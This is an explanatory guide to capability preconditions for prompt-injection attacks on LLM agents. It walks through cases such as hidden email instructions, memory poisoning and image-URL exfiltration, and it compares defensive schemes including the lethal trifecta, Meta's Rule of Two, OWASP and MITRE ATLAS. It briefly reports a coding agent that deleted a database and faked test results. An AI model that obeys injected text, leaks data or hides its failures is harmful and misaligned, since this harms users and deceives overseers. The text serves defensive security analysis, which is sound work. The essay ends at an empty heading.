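# Capability preconditions for attacks on LLM agents

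## Why the same injected text harms one agent and not another

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads a task, requests an operation such as opening a file or sending a message, receives the result and requests the next operation. Attackers exploit this by planting text where an agent will read it. What they gain depends on what the operator has allowed the agent to do or reach. An agent with no way to send data out cannot leak a document, even if the planted text controls the model completely. A precondition is a condition that must hold before an attack can work, and a capability precondition is one that concerns what the agent can do or reach.

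### The parts of an agent

In one turn of the agent loop, as described in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the task, the specifications of its tools and the results of earlier actions, and produces either an answer or a structured request to use a tool. A tool is an operation that other software carries out, such as searching a calendar or transferring money. The model writes only the request; the surrounding software, or harness, executes it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that the sequence of requests emerges at run time from a context that includes untrusted documents. A reviewer can therefore list only what an agent could do, not what it will do, which is why the analysis uses capabilities.

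Agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A company might run one MCP server for its ticket system and another for its shared files. Each server can expose several operations. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) cautions that searching tickets, changing records and administering the service carry different risks, even though they are grouped under one familiar name.

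Persistent memory consists of notes that the agent stores in one session and reads in later ones, such as a user's preference for morning meetings. A retrieval store is a collection of documents, such as a firm's personnel policies, from which a search step fetches passages into the model's context. *MalTool* (2026) treats the two as separate components. The distinction matters because the agent writes its own memory, sometimes on its own initiative, while a retrieval store often holds files from many people.

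A management interface is a page, port or API through which someone configures the agent, prompts it or gives it credentials. A typical example is a web dashboard with a field for an API key. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of the OpenClaw agent, sets out the principle that operators must protect every interface that can change an agent's state or behaviour. A stranger who can open the dashboard may not need to trick the model. These parts and their permissions make up the agent's configuration.

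### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it into the agent's input, which is direct injection, or it can arrive in content the agent reads while working for someone else, which is indirect injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does.

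Developers fixed a similar weakness in databases with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the values separately so that the engine never runs a value as a command. Language models have no such separation. Before each step, software joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and the tool results into a single sequence of tokens. Only special markers show where each part begins and ends (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*).

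In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much those markers affect a model's internal processing. They wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained classifiers on the model's internal activations, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the marker. When they marked text written in the style of the model's own reasoning as user input, the style overrode the label, and the classifier gave the text, on average, an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and 2% of being user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

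David C concludes that a model is an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority for them. So the worst outcome of an injection is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

Training has made prompt injection much harder, but developers do not claim to have solved it. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's statement that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attackers reached their goal against every model, in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts depending on the model. The organisers have repeated the contest, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model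 Technical Report* (2026). On a benchmark from Gray Swan, the company behind the contest, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published these figures about its own model, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces them.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes small models that researchers had hardened until stock attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries still broke up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen as known weak spots. Criminals have started using prompt injection too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October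 that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their users. An operator should expect some injected text to work eventually, and plan for what it can then do.

### One email, four agents

Suppose a stranger sends an email with instructions hidden in white text under the signature, and the recipient asks an agent to deal with the day's mail. Suppose also that the model always follows the hidden instructions, so that only the agent's capabilities vary.

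The simplest agent receives the text of that one message and shows a summary. The attacker gains control over the summary, which might state that a supplier's bank details have changed. The user may believe this more readily than the same claim in a stranger's email. The harm is real, but it depends on the user acting, and the attacker learns nothing unless the mail program loads remote images named in the summary. In that case, every image request is an outbound channel, a route by which data leaves for a place the attacker can read.

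If the agent can read the whole inbox, the hidden text can make it search for password resets or salary letters. The results appear on the user's own screen, so the attacker still has no copy, but he can now influence how the user sees other people's messages. In one scenario from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the user asked for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message made the agent leave out an email about a critical contract deadline and mark it as read. Leaving the email out requires only read access, but marking it as read requires permission to change the mailbox, which the description "can read email" easily hides.

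If the agent can also send mail, an attacker can use it to obtain anything it can find and to write to the user's colleagues from a genuine account. In a simulated case from Hofer and colleagues, the user asked only who else would attend a networking event, and text injected into the calendar entry made the agent email an address the attacker chose. The agent had to be able to both read and send for the attacker to get much of value. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule that the attack surface grows with the product of an agent's additions, not their sum. Nobody has tested that rule numerically, but the combination of reading and sending illustrates it. Requiring the user's approval for each message would help, though OpenAI's enterprise guide notes that approving the send does not undo the sensitive read or close other permitted routes.

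If an agent also keeps memory, the attack can outlast the email. The email can lead the agent to store a note that copies of invoices go to a certain address, and the agent will read that note in later sessions, even after the user has deleted the email. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes how state written through an untrusted channel is later retrieved through a trusted one, and how a tool call then gives it an authority it never had. By then the user's request may have nothing to do with the original message. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia told IT Pro (*What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*) that the risk is greatest where an assistant "remembers things and is allowed to do things", and that so far researchers have demonstrated the technique more than criminals have. Adding memory to the simple summariser would make the distortion last but would not make theft possible.

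### Four conditions to keep apart

The email example assumed that the model was equally obedient in every case. Real attacks also depend on how obedient the model is, what access the attacker has, and how the user behaves. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. An email disguised as a follow-up to a meeting led the agent to look up an employee's name and address in the mailbox and submit them to a public URL.

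| Condition | Question to answer | In the ChatGPT case |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can reach | Where can an outsider put text that the agent will read? | The target's inbox |
| What the agent can do | Which tools, data and destinations does the attack use? | Reading other messages; submitting data to a web address |
| What the user must do | Which request brings the agent to the text? | Asking for deep research on the day's emails about a new-employee process |
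| How readily the model obeys | How often does the text work once the agent reads it? | 50% of tests with that request |

Strictly speaking, only the agent's own abilities are capability preconditions. An operator can find them in the configuration and remove them. The inbox tool is one of these capabilities, but the attacker's access depends partly on the outside world, such as whether strangers can write to the inbox. An attack needs both a way to influence the system, which OpenAI calls a source, and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, which it calls a sink.

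A usable record notes all four, because a published success rate means little without the others. In the competition, participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew the exact action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not an estimate of how often attacks happen in the world. Whether an agent follows injected text also depends on the software around the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attacker success rate of 3.7% in browser tests of Opus 5 on its own, and zero across 129 scenarios with two added layers, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. The zero therefore reflects both the model's resistance and a limit on what the agent could do.

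It is also easy to confuse what an agent can do with what its written policy permits. Dong and colleagues gave models policies that barred the use of certain personal details, and a memo claiming that the task required those details. In 40 of 90 sessions under an explicit restriction, the models put barred details into a tool request. The experiment captured the requests without sending them, so it did not measure actual leaks. Still, it gives good reason to record what an agent is able to send, regardless of what its prompt forbids.

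### Possible does not mean successful

An attack fails if any of its capability preconditions is missing, no matter how the injected text is worded or which model runs the agent. Meeting all of them makes the attack possible but almost never guarantees success, and the preconditions alone don't determine how often it succeeds.

Hofer and colleagues ran an automated attack method against different models in the same simulated environments, with the same tools, so a capability check would have given the same result for each model. The attack succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and about 5% of the time against GPT-5.

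Repeated failed attacks do not show that a precondition is missing. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) discusses an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, but cautions that this record does not guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail, and advises against deploying a system where an injection could do irreversible damage. The lack of an outbound channel, if confirmed, is stronger evidence of safety than any number of failed attempts.

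The most common mistake is to treat a precondition for one attack pattern (the reusable description of an attack's steps, requirements and harm) as necessary for the harm itself. Another pattern may do the same harm by a different route. For example, if a record lists "can send email" as a precondition, an agent that can only open web addresses would appear safe, even though the ChatGPT attack sent its data to a web address.

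### What people use preconditions for

Security teams use capability preconditions first to choose which threats deserve attention. A team with a simple summariser can set aside mailbox theft once it has checked how the summary appears on screen, and spend its time on false summaries. Testers use the preconditions to pick attacks that could work on the agent they are testing and to find risky combinations of capabilities. OpenAI's enterprise guide recommends testing capabilities both singly and together, and names access to sensitive data combined with the ability to send data externally as a path to disclosure. When a vendor publishes an advisory about an exposed management page, for example, customers can check whether their deployment has that page and who can open it.

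Preconditions also help an operator decide which permissions to withhold. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between two developers that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Nobody would let a random correspondent send mail from an employee's account, so an agent reading mail from random correspondents should not be able to either. Under this rule, the agent needs a person's help to answer the mail it reads, though many buyers installed it to answer mail on its own.

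## Choosing a published scheme

An agent's privileges should fall to the level of whoever wrote the text it is reading. To apply that rule, a reviewer needs a list of privileges to check, and several published schemes provide one. The simplest has three conditions that a developer can go through in a few minutes, and the most detailed are catalogues with a separate entry for each attack technique. An agent can pass one scheme and fail another, because the schemes divide its abilities differently and cover different harms. An inbox assistant that can read all of a user's mail and mark messages as read, but cannot send anything, is a useful test case.

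### The lethal trifecta

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three capabilities in one agent:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data.

Data theft by prompt injection requires untrusted content that carries the attacker's instructions, private data that they want, and external communication that delivers the data to them.

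Each condition is a yes-or-no property of the whole agent, which is why Willison worries about people using MCP to combine tools from different sources. An agent with one connector that reads private files and another that fetches web pages meets all three conditions, even though each connector may look harmless alone. A single connector can also meet all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed the private data.

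The third condition is the easiest to get wrong, because it covers any web request, including one that the user triggers by clicking a link. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. The emails could contain images hosted on an outside server, and opening an email sent a request to that server. An attacker could use this to obtain download links for the user's files. A reviewer who checked only whether the agent could email outsiders would have judged it safe.

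The inbox assistant has private data and untrusted content. If the mail program never loads images or links that the assistant writes, the third condition is absent and the assistant cannot leak the mail. The trifecta does not cover the assistant hiding a message by marking it as read. Willison (2025) acknowledges this limit in *New prompt injection papers*, where he says that the model covers only data theft and that agents with tools face "even nastier risks".

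People use the trifecta to decide which capability to remove from an agent. Willison considers the outbound channel the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached eligible personal accounts in June 2026, limits outbound network requests. OpenAI says injected text can still reach the model and make its answers less accurate.

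Anthropic has since argued that a well-defended agent can keep all three capabilities. In August 2026 it published results for auto mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code in which software decides whether to allow an action, so the user does not have to approve each one. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 injection scenarios against three recent Claude models in this mode, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded. One Anthropic employee said the company should have called the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious package that a project's own test instructions tell the agent to run. The two sides disagree about whether a very low attack success rate is as good as removing a capability. An analyst recording preconditions would still list all three capabilities,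 because the agent still has them.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a rule that the developers of the Chromium browser use for code that handles untrustworthy input. It describes an agent by three properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

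An agent should have no more than two of these within a session, which lasts until the agent starts again with an empty context window. If a task needs all three, the agent must not work autonomously and needs supervision from a person or another reliable check.

The rule covers more harms than the trifecta because B includes sensitive systems as well as data, and C includes changing state as well as sending data. For example, marking a message as read changes the state of the mailbox, so the inbox assistant has all three properties and needs supervision under the rule. The hidden contract deadline in the injection competition showed that this supervision is warranted.

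Meta's rule assumes that nobody can yet reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Willison found support for this in *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Current models resist injection better than those of 2025, but the paper is a good reason to ask how hard the attackers tried before accepting a low attack success rate.

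Meta works through the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. A spam email tells the bot to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The developer can block this in three ways:

- Without A, the bot processes only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model.
- Without B, it has no access to sensitive data or systems.
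- Without C, it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

Removing A is harder than it looks, since a close friend may forward a stranger's email or lose control of an account.

Meta's other examples are a travel assistant, a web researcher and an internal coding agent. The travel assistant keeps A and B, because it searches the web and holds the user's personal details. It can still make bookings and pay deposits, but a person confirms each action, and it cannot visit web addresses it has constructed itself. The researcher keeps A and C. It browses freely and fills in forms, but in a sandboxed browser with no saved logins and little private information beyond the user's prompt. The coding agent keeps B and C so that it can change production systems without constant approval, and its developers filter everything it reads by author.

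In these examples, a property counts as absent once the developer has restricted it well enough. Meta classes the travel assistant as AB even though it can spend the user's money. The label AB therefore omits what an analyst most needs to know, which is the control that removed the C. If someone later drops the confirmation step, the agent becomes ABC without gaining any new tools.

That control may also be weaker than it looks. In a study that Anthropic published with its auto mode results, testers replaced one permission prompt for each of 1,053 paid developers with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6% of the developers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but Meta also lists users blindly confirming a warning as one way a compliant design can fail. An analyst should therefore count C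 as restricted, not absent, when an approval button is the only control.

### When an agent has A and C but not B

The most disputed part of the rule concerns agents that read untrusted text and can act on the world but cannot access anything sensitive. Meta writes that an injection against the AC version of Email-Bot would have "no meaningful impact". Its original diagram labelled each overlap between two properties "safe".

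Willison liked the rule but later objected to this part of it. He wrote that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm without any private data, and that an exception for that pair would make the rule less simple. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, including those that hold no private data. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that do not matter to its user's security, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta then changed "safe" to "lower risk" in the diagram.

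Ayzenberg's reply keeps the claim true by making B very broad. If B includes every system whose alteration would matter, an agent without B cannot alter anything that matters. The reviewer still has to decide which systems those are, and the rule's wording makes it easy to get this wrong. For example, an agent that reads suggestions from the public and edits a public wiki has no private data or secrets, so many reviewers would class it as AC. But an injected suggestion could make it deface every page. On Ayzenberg's reading, the wiki is a sensitive system, so the agent is ABC.

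His reply also considers only harm to the agent's user. Meta's web research agent can submit forms on any site, so a malicious page could make it post spam on strangers' sites without harming the user. Meta does not claim that the rule prevents this. It presents the rule as a way to avoid the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection, and says that satisfying it is not enough to protect against the spread of spam, agent mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule also excludes misinformation in the agent's answer, as a lower-consequence outcome. The AC claim is defensible within those limits, but it fails as a general test of whether an injection can do harm. A review should therefore record what every AC agent can change and who could be harmed by those changes.

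The rule is also unclear about memory. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blog's comments on Meta's post, questions whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. Its author guesses that Meta means any action that changes something, but thinks internal state will be crucial for agents that keep a persistent scratch pad.

The answer matters because Meta applies its limit to one session at a time. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's web page on Monday, with no access to anything sensitive, and saves a note. On Tuesday it starts a new session with permission to read and change the company's systems, and reads no outside content except that note. Monday's session has A and C, or only A if saving a note does not count. Tuesday's has B and C, provided the reviewer treats the agent's own notes as trustworthy. Both sessions comply, yet the stranger's text has reached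 an agent that can do serious damage. A reviewer can close this gap by treating any memory written in a session with A as an untrustworthy input to every later session that reads it.

### OWASP's questions

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, takes a broader approach. Its *Agentic AI* (2025) describes 17 threats and includes a "taxonomy navigator", a series of six questions about how an agent works. Each "yes" answer leads to a group of threats to examine.

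| Question about the agent | Threats that a yes opens |
|---|---|
| Does it work out for itself the steps needed to reach its goals? | Goal manipulation; misaligned and deceptive behaviour; actions that nobody can trace |
| Does it rely on stored memory for decisions? | Memory poisoning; cascading hallucinations, in which false information spreads and builds on itself |
| Does it act through tools, system commands or external integrations? | Tool misuse; privilege compromise; resource overload; unexpected code execution; abuse of protocols between agents; supply chain attacks |
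| Does it rely on authentication to verify users, tools or services? | Identity spoofing and impersonation |
| Does it need people in order to reach its goals or work effectively? | Overwhelming the human reviewer; manipulating the user |
| Does it rely on several interacting agents? | Poisoned communication between agents; human attacks on multi-agent systems; rogue agents |

These questions cover harms that the three-property rules omit. An attacker who tricks a booking agent into reserving 500 seats instead of one causes a loss without stealing any data. An attacker who floods an agent with expensive requests can exhaust its quota and run up a bill. OWASP also includes harms that need no attacker. One of its supply chain examples is a Replit coding agent that deleted a real database and then produced false test results to hide the failure.

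The questions are too coarse to serve as preconditions for individual attacks. For the inbox assistant, the answer to the third question is yes because it has a mail tool, and that answer alone selects all six threats in the row. One of them is unexpected code execution, which is impossible if the assistant cannot run code. The reviewer has to remove from each group the threats whose further conditions are not met. OWASP's scenarios help because they usually name the capability involved, such as a shell tool or permission to send email.

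OWASP's definition of memory poisoning covers both short-term and long-term memory, so an agent with no persistent memory may still meet the memory precondition because it keeps track of the current conversation. An analyst interested in attacks that outlast a session has to add persistent memory as a condition. OWASP leaves the security of retrieval stores largely to its older Top 10 for language-model applications, although one of its tool-misuse scenarios involves a poisoned vector database, which is a kind of retrieval store.

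A question's wording can also make a reviewer miss a threat. In one of OWASP's examples of user manipulation, injected text makes a business assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the user pays the wrong account. A simple email summariser can cause the same loss, but its reviewer might answer no to the fifth question because the summariser does its job without human help. It is safer to ask whether anyone acts on what the agent tells them.

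OWASP also published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. This shorter list of priorities, which runs from hijacked goals to rogue agents, is easier to use in training or in a report to management. The navigator's questions are still needed to determine whether a risk applies to a particular agent, because the list only shows which risks are important in general.

### Catalogues of techniques

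A catalogue of attack techniques can state conditions much more precisely because each technique has its own entry. SAFE-MCP (Security Analysis Framework for Evaluation of Model Context Protocol) is a catalogue for agents that use MCP. Each entry has a Prerequisites field for what must be true before the technique can work. Ubuntu's *Tech Talk* cites SAFE-MCP as an example of community work on agent security in connection with the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body.

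Such a field suits matching because its conditions belong to one technique. For an attack through a misleading tool description, the analyst would need to know whether the attacker can write or change a description that the agent loads, but not whether the agent can read email. A Rule of Two review would record both facts under the same letter, A.

The catalogue has a narrower scope than the other schemes. It may not cover an inbox assistant with a built-in mail tool and no MCP connection, even though that assistant is vulnerable to the same injected email. Contributors can also revise entries, and copies of the repository circulate, so an analyst should take prerequisites from the project's own repository and note the version.

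MITRE ATLAS is a wider catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by the non-profit research organisation MITRE. Each technique has an identifier and a description, and belongs to one or more tactics, which are the attacker's aims at a given stage of the attack. ATLAS links mitigations to the techniques they counter. Its case studies break an incident or research exercise into steps, each tied to a technique.

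ATLAS's case studies can help an analyst list the capabilities an agent must have for an attack to work, though ATLAS has no ready-made checklist of them. For example, if an attacker plants text in a shared document in one step and the agent emails a file in the next, the agent must have been able to read the document, open the file and send the email. The analyst should then check whether each capability was essential or whether the attacker could have used a different one.

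ATLAS identifiers are also useful as common names, within limits. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, matches its own categories to ATLAS techniques and to OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications, but describes the matches as conceptual and not one-to-one. For example, attacks that spread from agent to agent have no direct equivalent in ATLAS. Two patterns with the same identifier may therefore need different capabilities, so an analyst should check preconditions before copying them from one to the other.

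### Preconditions in research surveys

Dehghantanha also lists typical preconditions for eight attack surfaces, the parts of an agent system that an attacker can target. The table below adds a right-hand column that gives the type of each precondition.

| Attack surface | Typical preconditions | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and content | User input or accessible content | Attacker's access |
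| Retrieval store, when it is filled | Ability to change the collection | Attacker's access |
| Retrieval store, when it is searched | Unvetted sources; weak access control | Weakness |
| Tool | Tool present; weak schema | Agent's capability; weakness |
| API and cloud service | Over-broad access tokens | Agent's permissions |
| Memory | Writable memory | Agent's capability |
| Several agents | Open message channel; weak authentication | Attacker's access; weakness |
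| Supply chain | Trust in dependencies or plug-ins | Operator's practice |

This is a good starting point for a record, but only some of the entries are strict requirements. An attacker cannot poison an agent's memory unless that memory is writable, whereas a weak schema, meaning a loose definition of the inputs a tool accepts, only makes some attacks easier. The attack that forwards a user's mail to a stranger doesn't need a weak schema, because the agent uses the email tool as its developers intended. An analyst who treated a weak schema as necessary would wrongly clear every agent with a well-defined email tool. The survey's text states the condition better, requiring that the tool is present and that the model controls the values passed to it.

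Dehghantanha's survey separately describes five common attack paths, such as hidden instructions in a web page leading the model to misuse a tool. It lists preconditions by attack surface, so an analyst has to combine rows to get the preconditions for a complete path. For the web page example, these are content that the attacker can influence, from the prompt row, and a tool that can do the damage, from the tool row.

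*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) uses a finer classification. It reviews 98 sources and identifies 284 distinct attacks. For each attack, it records the attacker's access, the delivery channel, the point where the malicious content enters, the condition that activates it and the capability it abuses. Entry and activation are separate fields because they can happen at different times and in different parts of the system, as with a note planted in memory.

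Their rule for separating attacks helps in deciding how many records to keep. An attack counts as new if a different entry point or activation condition changes how it works, but not if only the victim model or the wording differs. Hidden instructions in a web page and in an email can therefore share a record when both exploit the model's confusion of instructions with data. Two attacks delivered in the same file need separate records if one relies on the model obeying text and the other on the computer running code, because removing the ability to run code stops only the second.

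The "abused capability" field records what an attack used, which may be more specific than what it needed. An analyst should therefore look for other routes to the same harm before treating the recorded capability as a precondition.

Some automated attack tools record the conditions for using each attack strategy. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PIMiner, which tests agents by generating injections and learning from the results. It stores each strategy in a file that lists the models and tasks the strategy suits, examples, and known conditions under which it fails. Before each test, one component compares the model and task with these files and selects the most relevant strategies.

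PIMiner then updates each strategy's file. It broadens the listed scope if the strategy succeeds on tasks outside it, and narrows the scope and adds a failure condition if the strategy keeps failing. Published catalogues rarely record failures this way, and they would be more useful if they did.

The conditions in these files mostly describe which models follow which kinds of text during which tasks. In one set of 21 test cases, PIMiner succeeded in 76.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 42.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025. A security team that adopts the format should record such results separately from capability preconditions, because a strategy that no longer works against one model may work again when the operator changes models.

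### Which scheme to use

| Scheme | What counts as a condition | Level of detail | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | Three properties of the whole agent | Very coarse | Data theft |
| Rule of Two | Three properties within one session | Very coarse | Data theft and high-impact unauthorised actions |
| OWASP navigator | Six yes-or-no questions about how the agent works | Coarse, leading to 17 threats | Most threats to agents, including some without an attacker |
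| SAFE-MCP | Prerequisites for each technique | Fine | Attacks involving MCP |
| MITRE ATLAS | Conditions the analyst derives from descriptions and case studies | Fine, but needs interpretation | Attacks on AI systems in general |
| Dehghantanha | Typical preconditions for each attack surface | Medium | Seven attacker goals, from data theft to fraud |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Separate fields for access, entry, activation and capability | Fine | Attacks with effects beyond a bad text answer |
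| Wang and colleagues | Suitable models and tasks; known failures | Fine, but mostly about obedience | The injected tasks in the test set |

The Rule of Two is the best choice for a first design review. Developers can apply it before writing any code, when removing a capability is still easy, and it catches unauthorised actions that the trifecta misses. Reviewers should record the control that rules out each missing letter and, if the result is AC, ask what the agent can change. The trifecta is still useful for explaining data theft to people who connect their own tools, because they can remember it and act on it without help.

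OWASP's navigator suits threat modelling well, because threat modelling needs a wider search. A team can work through the navigator's six questions in a meeting and then remove the threats that don't apply. The team should expect a long list, because the answer to the questions about planning and tools is yes for almost any agent.

Neither approach works for a team that has to compare many attack patterns with many agents. Fifty patterns and twenty agents make a thousand pairs, and most of the agents would share the same two or three letters. The team needs prerequisites for each technique. SAFE-MCP is the natural starting point if the agents use MCP, and the ATLAS case studies and the two surveys can fill in the rest. The team will have to rewrite the prerequisites in a single vocabulary, because a computer will not match "writable memory" in one source with "can save notes between sessions"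 in another.

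## Writing the precondition of an attack pattern

A team with a shared vocabulary for phrasing conditions still has to decide which conditions belong in a record. Accounts of real attacks rarely settle this, because they describe all the circumstances in which the attack worked, including the product, the model, the user's settings and the wording of the planted text. The attack would still have worked if most of those details had been different.

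The procedure below identifies the conditions that matter. It starts from the harm because analysts who start from the attacker's text tend to record the whole scenario.

1. Name the harm.
2. List the steps backwards from the harm, asking each time what had to happen just before.
3. For each step, write what must hold for it to work.
4. Sort these conditions into the four kinds: what the attacker can reach, what the agent can do, what the user must do and how readily the model obeys.
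5. Where different capabilities would do for the same step, join them with OR.
6. Delete each condition in turn, and leave it out of the record if a path to the harm remains.
7. Record what each step gives the attacker.

The harm should be something the victim would complain about. Dehghantanha separates outcomes, such as data theft and fraud, from enablers, such as extra privileges or a lasting foothold, which attackers want mainly for what they make possible. "The attacker controls the agent" is an enabler. Almost any agent that reads outside text meets its conditions, so a record that lists only this as the harm matches nearly every agent.

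How the conditions are sorted determines which ones a computer will later match. Only the agent's capabilities go into the requirement, and the other three kinds get their own fields. Part of an entry point still belongs in the requirement, because "reads email from outside the company" is an ability the operator can remove. The requirement leaves out whether the model will follow the instructions it reads, so it assumes the model follows all of them, as Dehghantanha tells operators to assume.

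The analyst has to join alternative capabilities into a single condition before testing which conditions can be deleted. Suppose an agent can both send email and open web addresses. If the analyst lists these as separate conditions, deleting either one still leaves the other as a path for data theft. The analyst would then strike out both, and the record would wrongly show that data theft needs no outbound channel.

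Software can help draft preconditions. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) uses a language model to propose the conditions and results of each step in an incident report, with one pass over the step and its neighbours and another over the whole report. The framework then merges near-duplicates, drops conditions that are unsupported or too general, and keeps a few for each step. But a report can support a condition that the attack didn't need. For example, it might mention the victim's email program in every paragraph even though the attack would have worked without that program. A person still has to check whether each condition was necessary.

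### Where the method comes from

The central idea comes from Templeton and Levitt's 2000 workshop paper, *A requires/provides model for computer attacks*, which describes an attack step by what it requires and what it provides. A step can follow an earlier one that provides something it requires, so an analyst can describe steps separately and have a program find the chains.

*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) uses the same division for attack graphs, which map the ways an attacker can chain exploits to reach a goal. In one example, an exploit copies files with rcp, an old network command. It requires that the attacker has a shell on a machine with rcp, that the victim's machine trusts that machine, and that a network connects the two. It provides the attacker's files on the victim's machine, where the next exploit can use them.

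Earlier researchers had used a model checker, a program that explores every possible state of a system. With only five machines and eight exploits, it ran for two hours and produced a graph of 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Ammann and colleagues needed at most 229 nodes for the same problem, one for each fact that could be true or false. They did this by assuming monotonicity, which means that an attacker never loses anything gained and no step prevents another.

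They admit that the assumption is sometimes false. For example, one exploit gives the attacker full control of a machine but crashes the login service it attacks. They model the service as still running, because an attacker with full control can usually restart it. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) still takes this approach, using MulVAL, a program that builds attack graphs by logical deduction.

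In the 2002 attack-graph model, an exploit always works once its preconditions hold, but a language model may ignore an injection. *ATAG* (2025), which extends MulVAL to AI agents, deals with this by including the language model's weaknesses in the rules. One rule makes an agent vulnerable to prompt injection if it receives the system's input, its model has a certain known weakness, and it has no input filter. A second rule requires that the first agent is vulnerable, the next agent's model has a weakness, and the next agent has internet access.

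The chaining works as Templeton and Levitt intended, but the conditions mix obedience with capability. An operator who replaced the model would have to review every rule that mentions its weaknesses. The condition about the filter is riskier still. Installing any filter makes the rule false, no matter how many injections get through, so filters belong in the notes on how often an attack succeeds.

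CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, has a Prerequisites field, which MITRE's *Schema Documentation* (2023) defines as the conditions that must exist for an attack of that type to succeed. SAFE-MCP has a similar field for MCP attacks. CAPEC records the attacker's skills and resources in separate fields, which prevents a common confusion between what the attacker needs and what the victim must have. It can also link a pattern to other patterns that may precede or follow it. Contributors have to enter these links by hand, and a computer cannot reliably match prerequisites written as free text.

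CAPEC also lists the weaknesses behind each attack. At least one must be present, and any one is enough, so the list already works as an OR. This suits software flaws but not agents, because an attack on an agent can succeed when every component works as designed. The security company Invariant Labs describes an example in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). It attributes the theft of private data through GitHub's official MCP server to the way the whole agent system fits together, and GitHub could not have fixed the problem by patching the server.

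The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, includes a metric called Attack Requirements for conditions that arise from how a system is deployed and run, such as the attacker needing a position on the network between the user and a server. Defences the attacker must defeat fall under a separate metric, Attack Complexity. This separation is worth copying because an outbound channel and a missing injection filter may both help an attacker, but only the channel is a capability.

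Attack Requirements has two values, None and Present. Present indicates that some condition exists but not what it is. FIRST also tells assessors to assume that the system is in whatever configuration the attack needs. This makes sense for measuring how bad a flaw can be, but an agent's operator wants to know whether the agent is in that configuration.

### The notation

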